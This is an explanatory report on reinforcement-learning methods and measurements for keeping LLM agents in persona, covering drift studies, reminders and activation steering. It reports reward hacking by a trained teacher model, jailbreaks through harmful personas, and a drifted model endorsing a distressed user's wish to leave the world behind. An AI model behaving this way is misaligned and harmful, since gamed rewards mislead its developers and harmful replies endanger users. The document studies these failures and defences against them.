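# Reinforcement learning for persona consistency and role-aware behaviour in LLM agents

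## What are a persona and a role, and how does reinforcement learning shape a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. The same model can write as a tax adviser, a grieving widower or Socrates. Developers use this ability to create game characters, simulated patients and pupils for practice, teams of software agents with different jobs, and the assistants that companies offer to the public. An agent's persona is the identity it has in such a use, and persona consistency means that its writing agrees with its profile and its own earlier statements. Reinforcement learning is one way to make a persona last, by scoring the model's own outputs and making the higher-scoring ones more likely.

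In a typical failure, a model plays a patient with depression, and after a few turns with a therapist, often a second model, the patient is thriving. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such patients as "instantly cured". Real patients don't recover like that, and a counselling system that practised on these simulated ones would wrongly learn that a few kind words are enough.

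### Persona and role

A persona is an agent's identity, made up of its traits, history, beliefs, knowledge and manner. A role is the job the agent is there to do, with the duties, knowledge and limits that come with it. The therapy simulation of Abdulhai and colleagues shows the difference. The patient's prompt gives the model a role (a patient in an online therapy session) and then a background. One background describes Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who attributes every success to luck and changes the subject when complimented. The therapist model gets a role and hardly any persona. Its instructions are to ask about contradictions, push gently past surface answers and never summarise the patient, but they include no name, age or past.

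An agent can lose its persona but keep its role, or the reverse. In a sample transcript from the same paper, the agent's profile describes a man who grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and works on sustainability at a brewery, but the agent introduces itself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. It contradicts its persona while still performing its role, which is to chat and share stories about its life. In another transcript, an agent playing a student asks about neurotransmitters and then gives the teacher's answer in the same message. Nothing in that message conflicts with the student's profile, but the agent is no longer playing only the student.

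Some researchers don't distinguish between a persona and a role. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey, treats "role" as another name for an assigned persona. In *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) class occupations under "demographic persona", so for them "You are a mathematician" assigns a persona. They also describe character personas, which are well-known real or fictional individuals, and individualised personas, which are built from one person's data and change with it. The categories can overlap, as when Socrates serves as somebody's personal philosophy tutor. This scheme sorts personas by how specific their source material is. Judging an agent also requires knowing what its persona is for, and the literature often mixes three settings in which that purpose differs.

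A role-playing agent speaks as a character described in a written profile, such as Hermione Granger, and is judged by how closely it resembles that character. Its users usually want the character's company.

A user simulator plays a human user so that developers can train or test another system against it. Alex is one example. Another is in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, where a simulated person writes the request and answers the agent's clarifying questions. A user simulator is judged by how closely it matches the way such a person would really behave, which includes being vague, stubborn or hard to help.

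The assistant persona is the character a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it another. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe this persona as targeted yet under-specified, and call shaping it directly "character training".

Whether a behaviour is right can depend on the setting. A model playing Iago may lie to Othello, and a simulated patient who rejects every suggestion may be an excellent simulation, but a company's assistant that rejected every suggestion would be broken.

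### What a prompt does, and what imitation leaves out

The usual way to assign a persona is with a system prompt. These instructions come before the conversation, and the model processes them again, along with the dialogue so far, each time it replies. In *PersonaCUABench*, the prompt consists of a preamble ("You are role-playing a person with the following profile. Stay fully in character"), the profile, and rules that include the user's goal. Another instruction asks for the message this person would send. The benchmark also has a version without a persona, in which the agent receives the original request word for word and the simulated user, who answers questions, is prompted with the preamble "You are a person."

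*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* calls prompting the predominant approach. Prompting is attractive because it needs no training. It changes the model's input but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the profile is part of the input, it uses tokens on every turn and has to fit within the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Chen and colleagues list both as drawbacks. When a reply contradicts the profile, the model's weights don't change in response.

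Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example dialogues to adjust the model's weights so that each token of the example response becomes more probable, given what precedes it. For a persona, the input is the scenario, the profile and the conversation so far, and the target is the character's next line.

SFT does not distinguish a contradiction from a harmless change of wording. If the example line is "I grew up in Wisconsin", SFT makes "Wisconsin" more probable and "Oregon" less probable, as intended. But it also makes "grew up" more probable at the expense of "was raised", which would have been fine. The model also writes no replies of its own during SFT, so training does not correct the lapses it would make by itself at line 30 of a conversation. If one of the examples contradicts its profile, SFT teaches the contradiction too.

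In *Character-R1*, which presents a method for training role-playing agents, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that models trained to imitate dialogues learn surface behaviour and step out of character when the situation gets complicated. They are making the case for their own alternative, and experiments are needed to show how much a model can learn from good examples. The narrower point, that SFT has no separate penalty for contradiction, follows from how SFT works.

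### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule for choosing the next output.

1. Sample. The policy receives a prompt (Alex's profile, the conversation so far, the therapist's latest remark) and writes one or more replies.
2. Score. A reward model, an LLM judge or a fixed rule turns each reply into a number, the reward. (A reward model is a network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer.)
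3. Compute the advantage. This is the reward minus a baseline, some estimate of what a reply to this prompt normally earns.
4. Update. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the tokens of replies with a positive advantage become more probable and those of replies with a negative advantage less so.
5. Restrain. A penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT.

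Then the changed policy writes fresh replies and the cycle starts again. A contradiction now has a price, provided that the scorer catches it.

The restraint needs a little more explanation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the whole procedure as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

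where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. It is zero when they are identical, and $\beta$ sets the price per unit of distance, hence the name KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on text of the kind it learned from, so a policy that wanders far away collects scores that mean little. And without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. For a character that could be a stock phrase.

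### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the size of each update. For every token it takes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the reply. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

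with $A$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 10% in a reply with a positive advantage. Raising it to 12% brings credit, and raising it further brings none. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose. It caps the gain from a change in the right direction, but if an update has accidentally made a good token less probable, the full loss still counts.

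Clipping compares the policy with a slightly earlier version of itself, so many small permitted updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with the reference model, which typically dates from before reinforcement learning began.

PPO's usual baseline comes from a value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, since the reward model usually scores only the end of a response while the value function has to be accurate at every token. The paper's answer, devised for mathematical problems, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It does away with the value function, samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's own training run) and uses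 their average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the therapist pays Alex a compliment, the policy writes four replies, and they earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the differences are −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. Their squares average 0.02, whose square root, about 0.141, is the standard deviation. The advantages come out at about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes every token of the worst reply less probable and every token of the best one more probable, and the two in the middle contribute nothing except through the KL penalty. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a substitute for PPO's clipping, notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

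GRPO compares each reply's reward with the others in its group, so it reinforces the best reply even though a reward of 0.6 may be poor in absolute terms. If all four replies had earned 0.4, the model would learn nothing from them. Rewards of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 produce the same ±1.41 as the example, though the differences are ten times smaller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias in favour of prompts whose scores vary little. One proposed remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but that gives less weight to prompts where nearly every response failed and a few succeeded, which may be the ones most worth learning from. If the judge scoring the replies is fallible, a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, which GRPO would amplify.

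Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss, while PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. The penalty is common but optional. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it.

### DPO and KTO

PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training and the scorer grades them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) are offline in their basic form. They train the policy on a fixed set of responses labeled before training starts.

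DPO requires a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. Maiya and colleagues, for example, take the preferred response from a teacher model instructed to play a certain character, and the rejected one from the model they want to train, which gets no such instructions.

The method starts from the same KL-penalised goal as ordinary reinforcement learning. Mathematically, the best possible policy for that goal gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When one compares two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

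$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order cause the largest changes to the weights.

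KTO does not need pairs of replies to compare, only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable (*KTO*, 2024). It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses unequally. The formula accordingly has separate weights for good and bad examples, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Such binary labels suit persona data rather well, because a line either fits the profile or doesn't. Abdulhai and colleagues obtain their KTO labels by rounding each line's consistency score to 0 or 1.

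Whether methods such as DPO and KTO count as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of naming. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", while Abdulhai and colleagues classify KTO as offline reinforcement learning. The practical difference is that responses collected before training may not include the new mistakes a model starts to make as training changes it.

### Where the reward comes from

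Reinforcement learning can score a conversation turn by turn or as a whole. Abdulhai and colleagues use turn-level rewards, treating each utterance as one action, which the policy generates from the dialogue so far. A conversation-level reward is a single score for the entire dialogue. If a model playing a depressed patient suddenly sounds recovered at line 8 of 40, a single final score penalises all the patient's lines, including the good ones, whereas turn-level scores can single out line 8. But a patient whose mood lifts slightly on every turn may pass each turn-level check even though the portrayal fails as a whole. *DeepSeekMath* addresses a similar choice in mathematics, between one reward for the finished answer and one for each reasoning step. In its stepwise version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow, so poor later steps also lower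 the advantage of an early mistake. The same calculation can be applied to turns in a dialogue.

An LLM judge is a language model used to score another model's output. In Abdulhai and colleagues' simplest setup, the judge receives a profile and one line by the character, writes a sentence of reasoning, and answers whether the line contradicts the profile. The answer is recorded as 0 or 1. This kind of judge can assess meaning as well as wording and is practical to use on thousands of lines, but its scores are themselves a model's output and may be wrong.

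A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule. In the mathematical setting of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a response gets 1 if its answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues point out that role-play has no objective final answer. A verifiable reward for role-play therefore has to rely on something a program can check, such as whether a keyword appears, and it measures only that.

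Both kinds of reward allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a case from earlier work on training a teacher model against a simulated student. The student did not keep to its persona. It gave in easily when the teacher suggested a different learning style that happened to be easier to teach, so the teacher could improve its score by changing the student.

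A reward for consistency can itself be exploited. A model playing Alex can answer every question with "I just got lucky" without ever contradicting the profile, and a judge that receives one line at a time cannot detect the repetition. The KL penalty, scaled by $\beta$, discourages such a policy, but a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it.

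## How do agents lose their persona over a long interaction?

Persona drift is movement away from the assigned or intended persona during an interaction. Li and colleagues measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by having LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, chat with itself. According to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), significant drift appeared within eight rounds.

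Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as a cause. A language model computes each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones, and the weights (the model's attention) add up to one. A 200-token profile makes up half of a 400-token conversation but only 2.5% of an 8,000-token one. Attention isn't spread evenly, so the profile's share of it may fall less than that, but every new message takes some of the total. Their remedy, split-softmax, reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt.

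Much newer models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four LLM judges without access to the persona instructions rated the latest stretch on an 18-item ADHD symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

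Some of that fall may simply reflect how conversations normally go, since the judges rate only the symptoms visible in four messages, and a student who has already described the lost homework has little reason to mention it again. But Leins and colleagues point to earlier work in which models still described themselves in line with the persona when asked directly, even though their spontaneous behaviour had moved away from it, so interviewing the character would miss this kind of drift.

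### Finding the assistant inside the model

A chat model with no assigned persona can also drift away from the assistant persona its developer trained. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes to produce each token, and a list of them can be treated as a point in space.

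The researchers drew up 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, with five system prompts for each. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt and used an LLM judge to discard answers in which it hadn't taken on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that default vector and the average of the vectors for full role-play:

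$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar h_{\text{role }i}$$

Projecting the activations of any later reply onto $v$ shows how near the model is to its usual assistant state.

Two checks suggest that the axis is more than a by-product of the subtraction. Lu and colleagues searched separately for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, and in all three models it nearly matched the axis, with the default assistant close to one end. Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but it gave São Paulo as its birthplace when its activations were pushed away from the assistant end.

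Another model played the user in conversations across four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns. The three models under test received no system prompt. They stayed within their usual range in coding and writing, but all three moved well towards the other end of the axis in therapy and philosophy, with each of three simulated users.

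The drift was less gradual than the plotted averages suggest. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, and demands that the model describe its inner experience, moved it away. Therapy conversations contain more of these disclosures and demands as they go on, so the model moves further from the assistant end.

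Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39–0.52. *Demon* produced more harmful answers than *angel*, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant end. In one longer conversation, Llama drifted as a simulated user grew attached to it, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

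### Drift in coding sessions

Coding looked safe in those experiments. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found otherwise. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors who had worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits files and runs commands over many hours. (A few donors had used them for writing and other work.)

Asking a model about itself in the middle of a session would alter the rest of the session. Ding and colleagues therefore copied the conversation up to a chosen point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. Their five main questions were about the model as a coder, such as its favourite programming language and whether it tires of helping with bugs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer gets 3 if it disclaims having preferences and 0 if it simply names Python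 and praises it.

The same question was also asked after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, counting messages in both directions. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. Plain identity questions produced very little, so the models still identified themselves correctly. The change was in how readily they expressed tastes and described experiences.

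Whether this counts as losing a persona depends on the persona a developer wants. The scoring counts a hedged answer as correct, but a developer who wanted an assistant with opinions would prefer the drifted version. A small gap can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.1 looks perfectly stable with a gap of −0.05, but it expressed preferences in both conditions, scoring only 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session.

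The size of the effect is uncertain too. The usual judge found an average gap of 0.165 across 57 sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model under test. Other judges disagreed even about its direction, and the consensus of five was 0.037 on the three-point scale. Judges agreed more about differences between models, with every family of judges putting Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Tests in September 2026 with the usual judge gave 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra, so some newer models still have the problem.

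Long sessions regularly go through compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary to save space. This does not seem to reduce the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for "no meaningful change".

To test how drift affects deployed agents in practice, Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Four Claude models complied less often after real sessions than after filler, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points, and their replies were typically several times longer. Such replies would break a program that passes them straight to a command line. One of the four, Opus 4.1, gave replies seven to ten times as long but showed no drift gap, so the formatting failures can't simply be a consequence of the persona drift that the questions measure.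 When the instruction fixed the exact output, such as one word or a given line of JSON, the long session did not reduce compliance in the one model tested.

The history is also useful. Three models chose the next tool call's arguments more accurately when given the session's own recent history than when given an unrelated session of equal length. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the file paths and error messages still in view, though the advantage is statistically weaker when failed calls count as zero. Still, an operator who restarts a session to remove drift would also lose that information.

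### Why the two studies disagree about coding

The timing of the drift counts against session length as the explanation, even though Lu and colleagues stopped at 15 turns and Ding and colleagues worked with thousands of steps. Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and 0.68 by step 25. Over the whole collection, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Most of these tests showed the model a limited stretch of history, but supplying the full history gave the same pattern.

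The choice of models doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies tested Qwen 3 32B. The model stayed in its assistant range during Lu and colleagues' coding conversations but showed a drift gap in all 57 sessions of the other study.

The studies differ more in what they measured. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model's tastes. Such questions resemble the messages that moved models along the axis in the first study, but they can't produce the gap alone, because they were also asked after the filler. A model might be fully in its assistant state while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

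Ding and colleagues tested the connection directly on Qwen by pushing its activations back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The projection recovered as intended, but the judge's scores fell by 0.24. This makes it unlikely that the two studies measured the same quantity, although a test on one model at one layer doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant.

The remaining difference is who wrote the transcripts. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, each model wrote its own side. In the 23-model comparison, nearly every model had to continue a history in which Claude had written the assistant's messages, as if those messages were its own. Part of the gap may therefore come from imitating Claude's manner. Consistent with this, Claude Code histories caused roughly twice as much drift as Codex CLI histories in the same model. But imitating another model can't explain the whole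 gap, because the session came from Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 itself had a gap of 0.63. The decisive test would be to take both measures while each model works through its own long coding session, but nobody has done this yet.

### When the persona drops out of the system prompt

In the experiments so far, the model's instructions stayed in place. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studies an agent that lost them. "Paul" was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user through the chat service Discord. Between conversations, the software sent it "heartbeats", scheduled prompts to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could use Discord.

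The persona disappeared because the software supplied it when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The resumed session kept the conversation history, including Paul's own messages, but used the underlying program's generic system prompt. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated heartbeats had gradually erased the persona, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

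When the agent received the persona only at the start, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one failure, compared with none of 20 when it received the persona on every turn. The failures were treating Paul as another person, not recognising the channel, and answering a human with the code meant for heartbeats. The damage was as great after one heartbeat as after fifteen. When Fraile Navarro restored the persona mid-conversation, the agent spoke as Paul again in all five trials.

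After losing the prompt, the agent still kept the persona in all 20 sessions where the preceding exchange was a conversation with a human and contained many references to Paul. The heartbeat was automated and contained almost nothing about Paul, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The reversion often didn't show in ordinary replies. When the greeting didn't mention Paul's name, all ten unprompted agents replied normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking. Among agents that had seemingly recovered after the user contradicted them, only one of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose prompt had remained. (These counts use a coding scheme refined after the raters disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) The ADHD students showed the reverse pattern, in which self-descriptions could hold while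 behaviour faded, so a test of persona drift needs to check both.

The study covers one model and one program, so its rates may not apply to others. But the fault is an ordinary software bug, and other users reported it independently. Before attributing drift to the model, a developer should check what the system prompt contained on the turn where the drift appeared.

### The pull of the other speaker

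The other speaker's words can also influence an agent. To isolate this influence, Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves or against a different model. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and style, then compared the vectors from the end of the debates.

Against its own copy, each model settled into a recognisable region whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. (They recall a more famous case from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, in which conversations between two copies mostly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols.) The measure of a partner's influence is how far a model moved from its own region towards the partner's:

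$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the endpoints of models A and B when each debates itself, and $m_A$ is A's endpoint when it debates B. A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B, and 1 means that it moved the whole distance in that direction.

GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.266. Across 17 pairings, partners finished an average of 23.6% closer together than their separate endpoints, though one pair moved slightly apart. Models debating Claude Haiku also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. But partners still moved considerably in other directions, so the result wasn't a simple blend of two styles.

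The debaters had only a simple role, supporter or opponent, with no biography, yet some still drifted from that role. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive over the debate, while Grok 4.1 held an extreme position throughout. A simulated patient talking to a therapist model is under the same kind of influence, and a drift towards the therapist's calm, constructive tone would look like recovery.

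### Comparing the explanations

When a persona exists only in a prompt, the most natural explanation for drift is that the model attends less to the prompt as the interaction goes on. If so, drift should grow gradually and ease when the prompt is repeated, and Leins and colleagues found both. Lost attention can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues recorded, because their models had no system prompt. It also fits poorly with a gap that appears at the first step of a coding session and then stays level.

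A pull towards the assistant persona explains why Paul's agent reverted specifically to being Claude. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when they told Qwen to play an insider-trading broker. After several harmless how-to questions, its activations were back in the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. A heartbeat is also a small, bounded task, which may be why one was enough to bring Claude back. But this pull can't be the general cause of drift, because emotional conversations and coding sessions moved models away from the assistant persona.

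If agents accommodate to the other speaker, their persona could shift in either direction. This fits the debates, the strong effect of the latest user message, and the difference between Claude Code and Codex histories. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may add to the effect. Accommodation doesn't explain why Paul's agent became Claude when nobody in the conversation was talking like Claude.

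The three causes seem to operate together. A reply depends on the prompt, habits from training and the recent conversation, so a persona supported only by the prompt is lost when the other two favour different behaviour. This interpretation draws on separate experiments that used different models and measures. None of the 2026 studies recorded attention to the persona prompt while also varying the conversation partner, which would be necessary to determine how much each cause contributes.

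### What reminders and steering achieve without training

Leins and colleagues compared reminders across 1,200 conversations, 200 per condition. Some agents received a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, and others received the complete profile again. These reminders came either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved far enough from its first value. In another condition, a separate monitoring model received the profile, the recent messages and the item-by-item scores, and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

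| What the agent received | Score at first rating | Score at last rating | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full profile, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full profile, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

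The last column covers only the period after the eighth turn, when the first reminder could arrive. By then all groups had lost several points, which is why a cut of 87% still leaves a fall from 26.6 to 18.9. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, and it didn't save reminders because the scores crossed the threshold so often.

The tailored instruction did best by a wide margin, but the comparison was biased in its favour. The monitor used the same symptom items that the judges used for the final score, so it steered the agent towards what they would measure. It also aimed to restore the agent's behaviour from the first four turns, whether or not that had been a good portrayal. The simpler method of repeating the full profile slows the drift by roughly a third, and that result is easier to trust.

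Those reminders worked for one reply and were then removed from the conversation, and the scores fell again until the next reminder. Ding and colleagues kept their reminder in the conversation. It is about 78 tokens long, states the assistant's identity and gives an example of a correctly formatted command. On Sonnet 5 it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect was still present about 100 messages later. Repeating the instruction at the start and again just before the question did equally well, at 2.99.

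Even irrelevant exchanges in the same format, such as a request for bare unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any orderly interruption. The rest may be inflated because the reminder supplies the answer that the judge rewards. It includes the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and the questions then ask about preferences. The reminder also raised the success rate on four formatting tasks that it didn't mention, from 82.1% to 90.2%, but the unit conversions raised it almost as much, to 89.4%.

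Steering changes the activations and leaves the conversation alone. Lu and colleagues' version, activation capping, acts only when a reply strays too far from the assistant end of the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $v$ the axis (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ the lowest projection allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. A projection of 12 makes the minimum zero and nothing changes. A projection of 7 makes it −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection up to 10. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

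The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a persona suited to giving harmful answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. They also replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages. The capped Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

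Capping requires access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use it. It also protects only the assistant persona. If a model were playing Alex, the self-doubting technician, capping would hold it near the assistant's typical state, which is wrong for that role. For an assigned persona, the practical alternative to training is to keep the profile in the system prompt on every turn and repeat it during the conversation. An experiment that compares a trained model only with one given its profile once, at the start, uses too weak a baseline.

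## Can persona consistency be measured well enough to reward?

Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so the reward has to come from an automatic measure. Current measures are good enough to train an agent not to openly contradict its profile. They are much less reliable for measuring how well the agent plays its character. An agent can get full marks by revealing nothing about itself, and it loses marks if its character changes for a good reason.

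### Three ways to count contradictions

Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures. Each relies on an LLM judge, written $J$, which returns 1 for "consistent" and 0 for "inconsistent".

Prompt-to-line consistency compares the character's lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$ with the prompt $P$, which contains the profile:

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency ignores the profile and compares each line with the character's own earlier lines. It covers facts that the character makes up along the way, which the profile can't settle:

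$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because of the minimum, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line. The sum starts at the second line because the first has nothing to contradict.

Question-and-answer (Q&A) consistency tests what the agent answers when asked directly. The judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions from the profile, together with the correct answers $a_k$. The agent answers them at every point $t$ in the conversation, and the judge checks each answer $\hat a_{t,k}$:

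$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

Suppose Alex, the 34-year-old IT technician, speaks ten lines. In line 2 he mentions being an only child, which his profile doesn't cover. In line 3 he gives his age as 41, in line 6 he claims to teach mathematics, and in line 9 he talks about his sister. Lines 3 and 6 contradict the profile, so prompt-to-line consistency is 8/10, or 0.8. Only line 9 contradicts an earlier line, so line-to-line consistency is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the Q&A score, the agent answers five questions after each line, 50 answers in all. If its only error is giving the wrong job from line 6 onwards, five answers are wrong and the score is 45/50, or 0.9.

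The metrics require very different numbers of model calls. A character with 60 lines needs 60 judgements for prompt-to-line consistency, but comparing every pair of lines would take 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge each new line with the whole history and asking it to list the earlier lines that conflict with the new one. That takes 59 calls, though the prompts get longer with each line. With five questions, Q&A consistency takes 300 answers from the agent and 300 more calls to grade them.

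### What each measure misses

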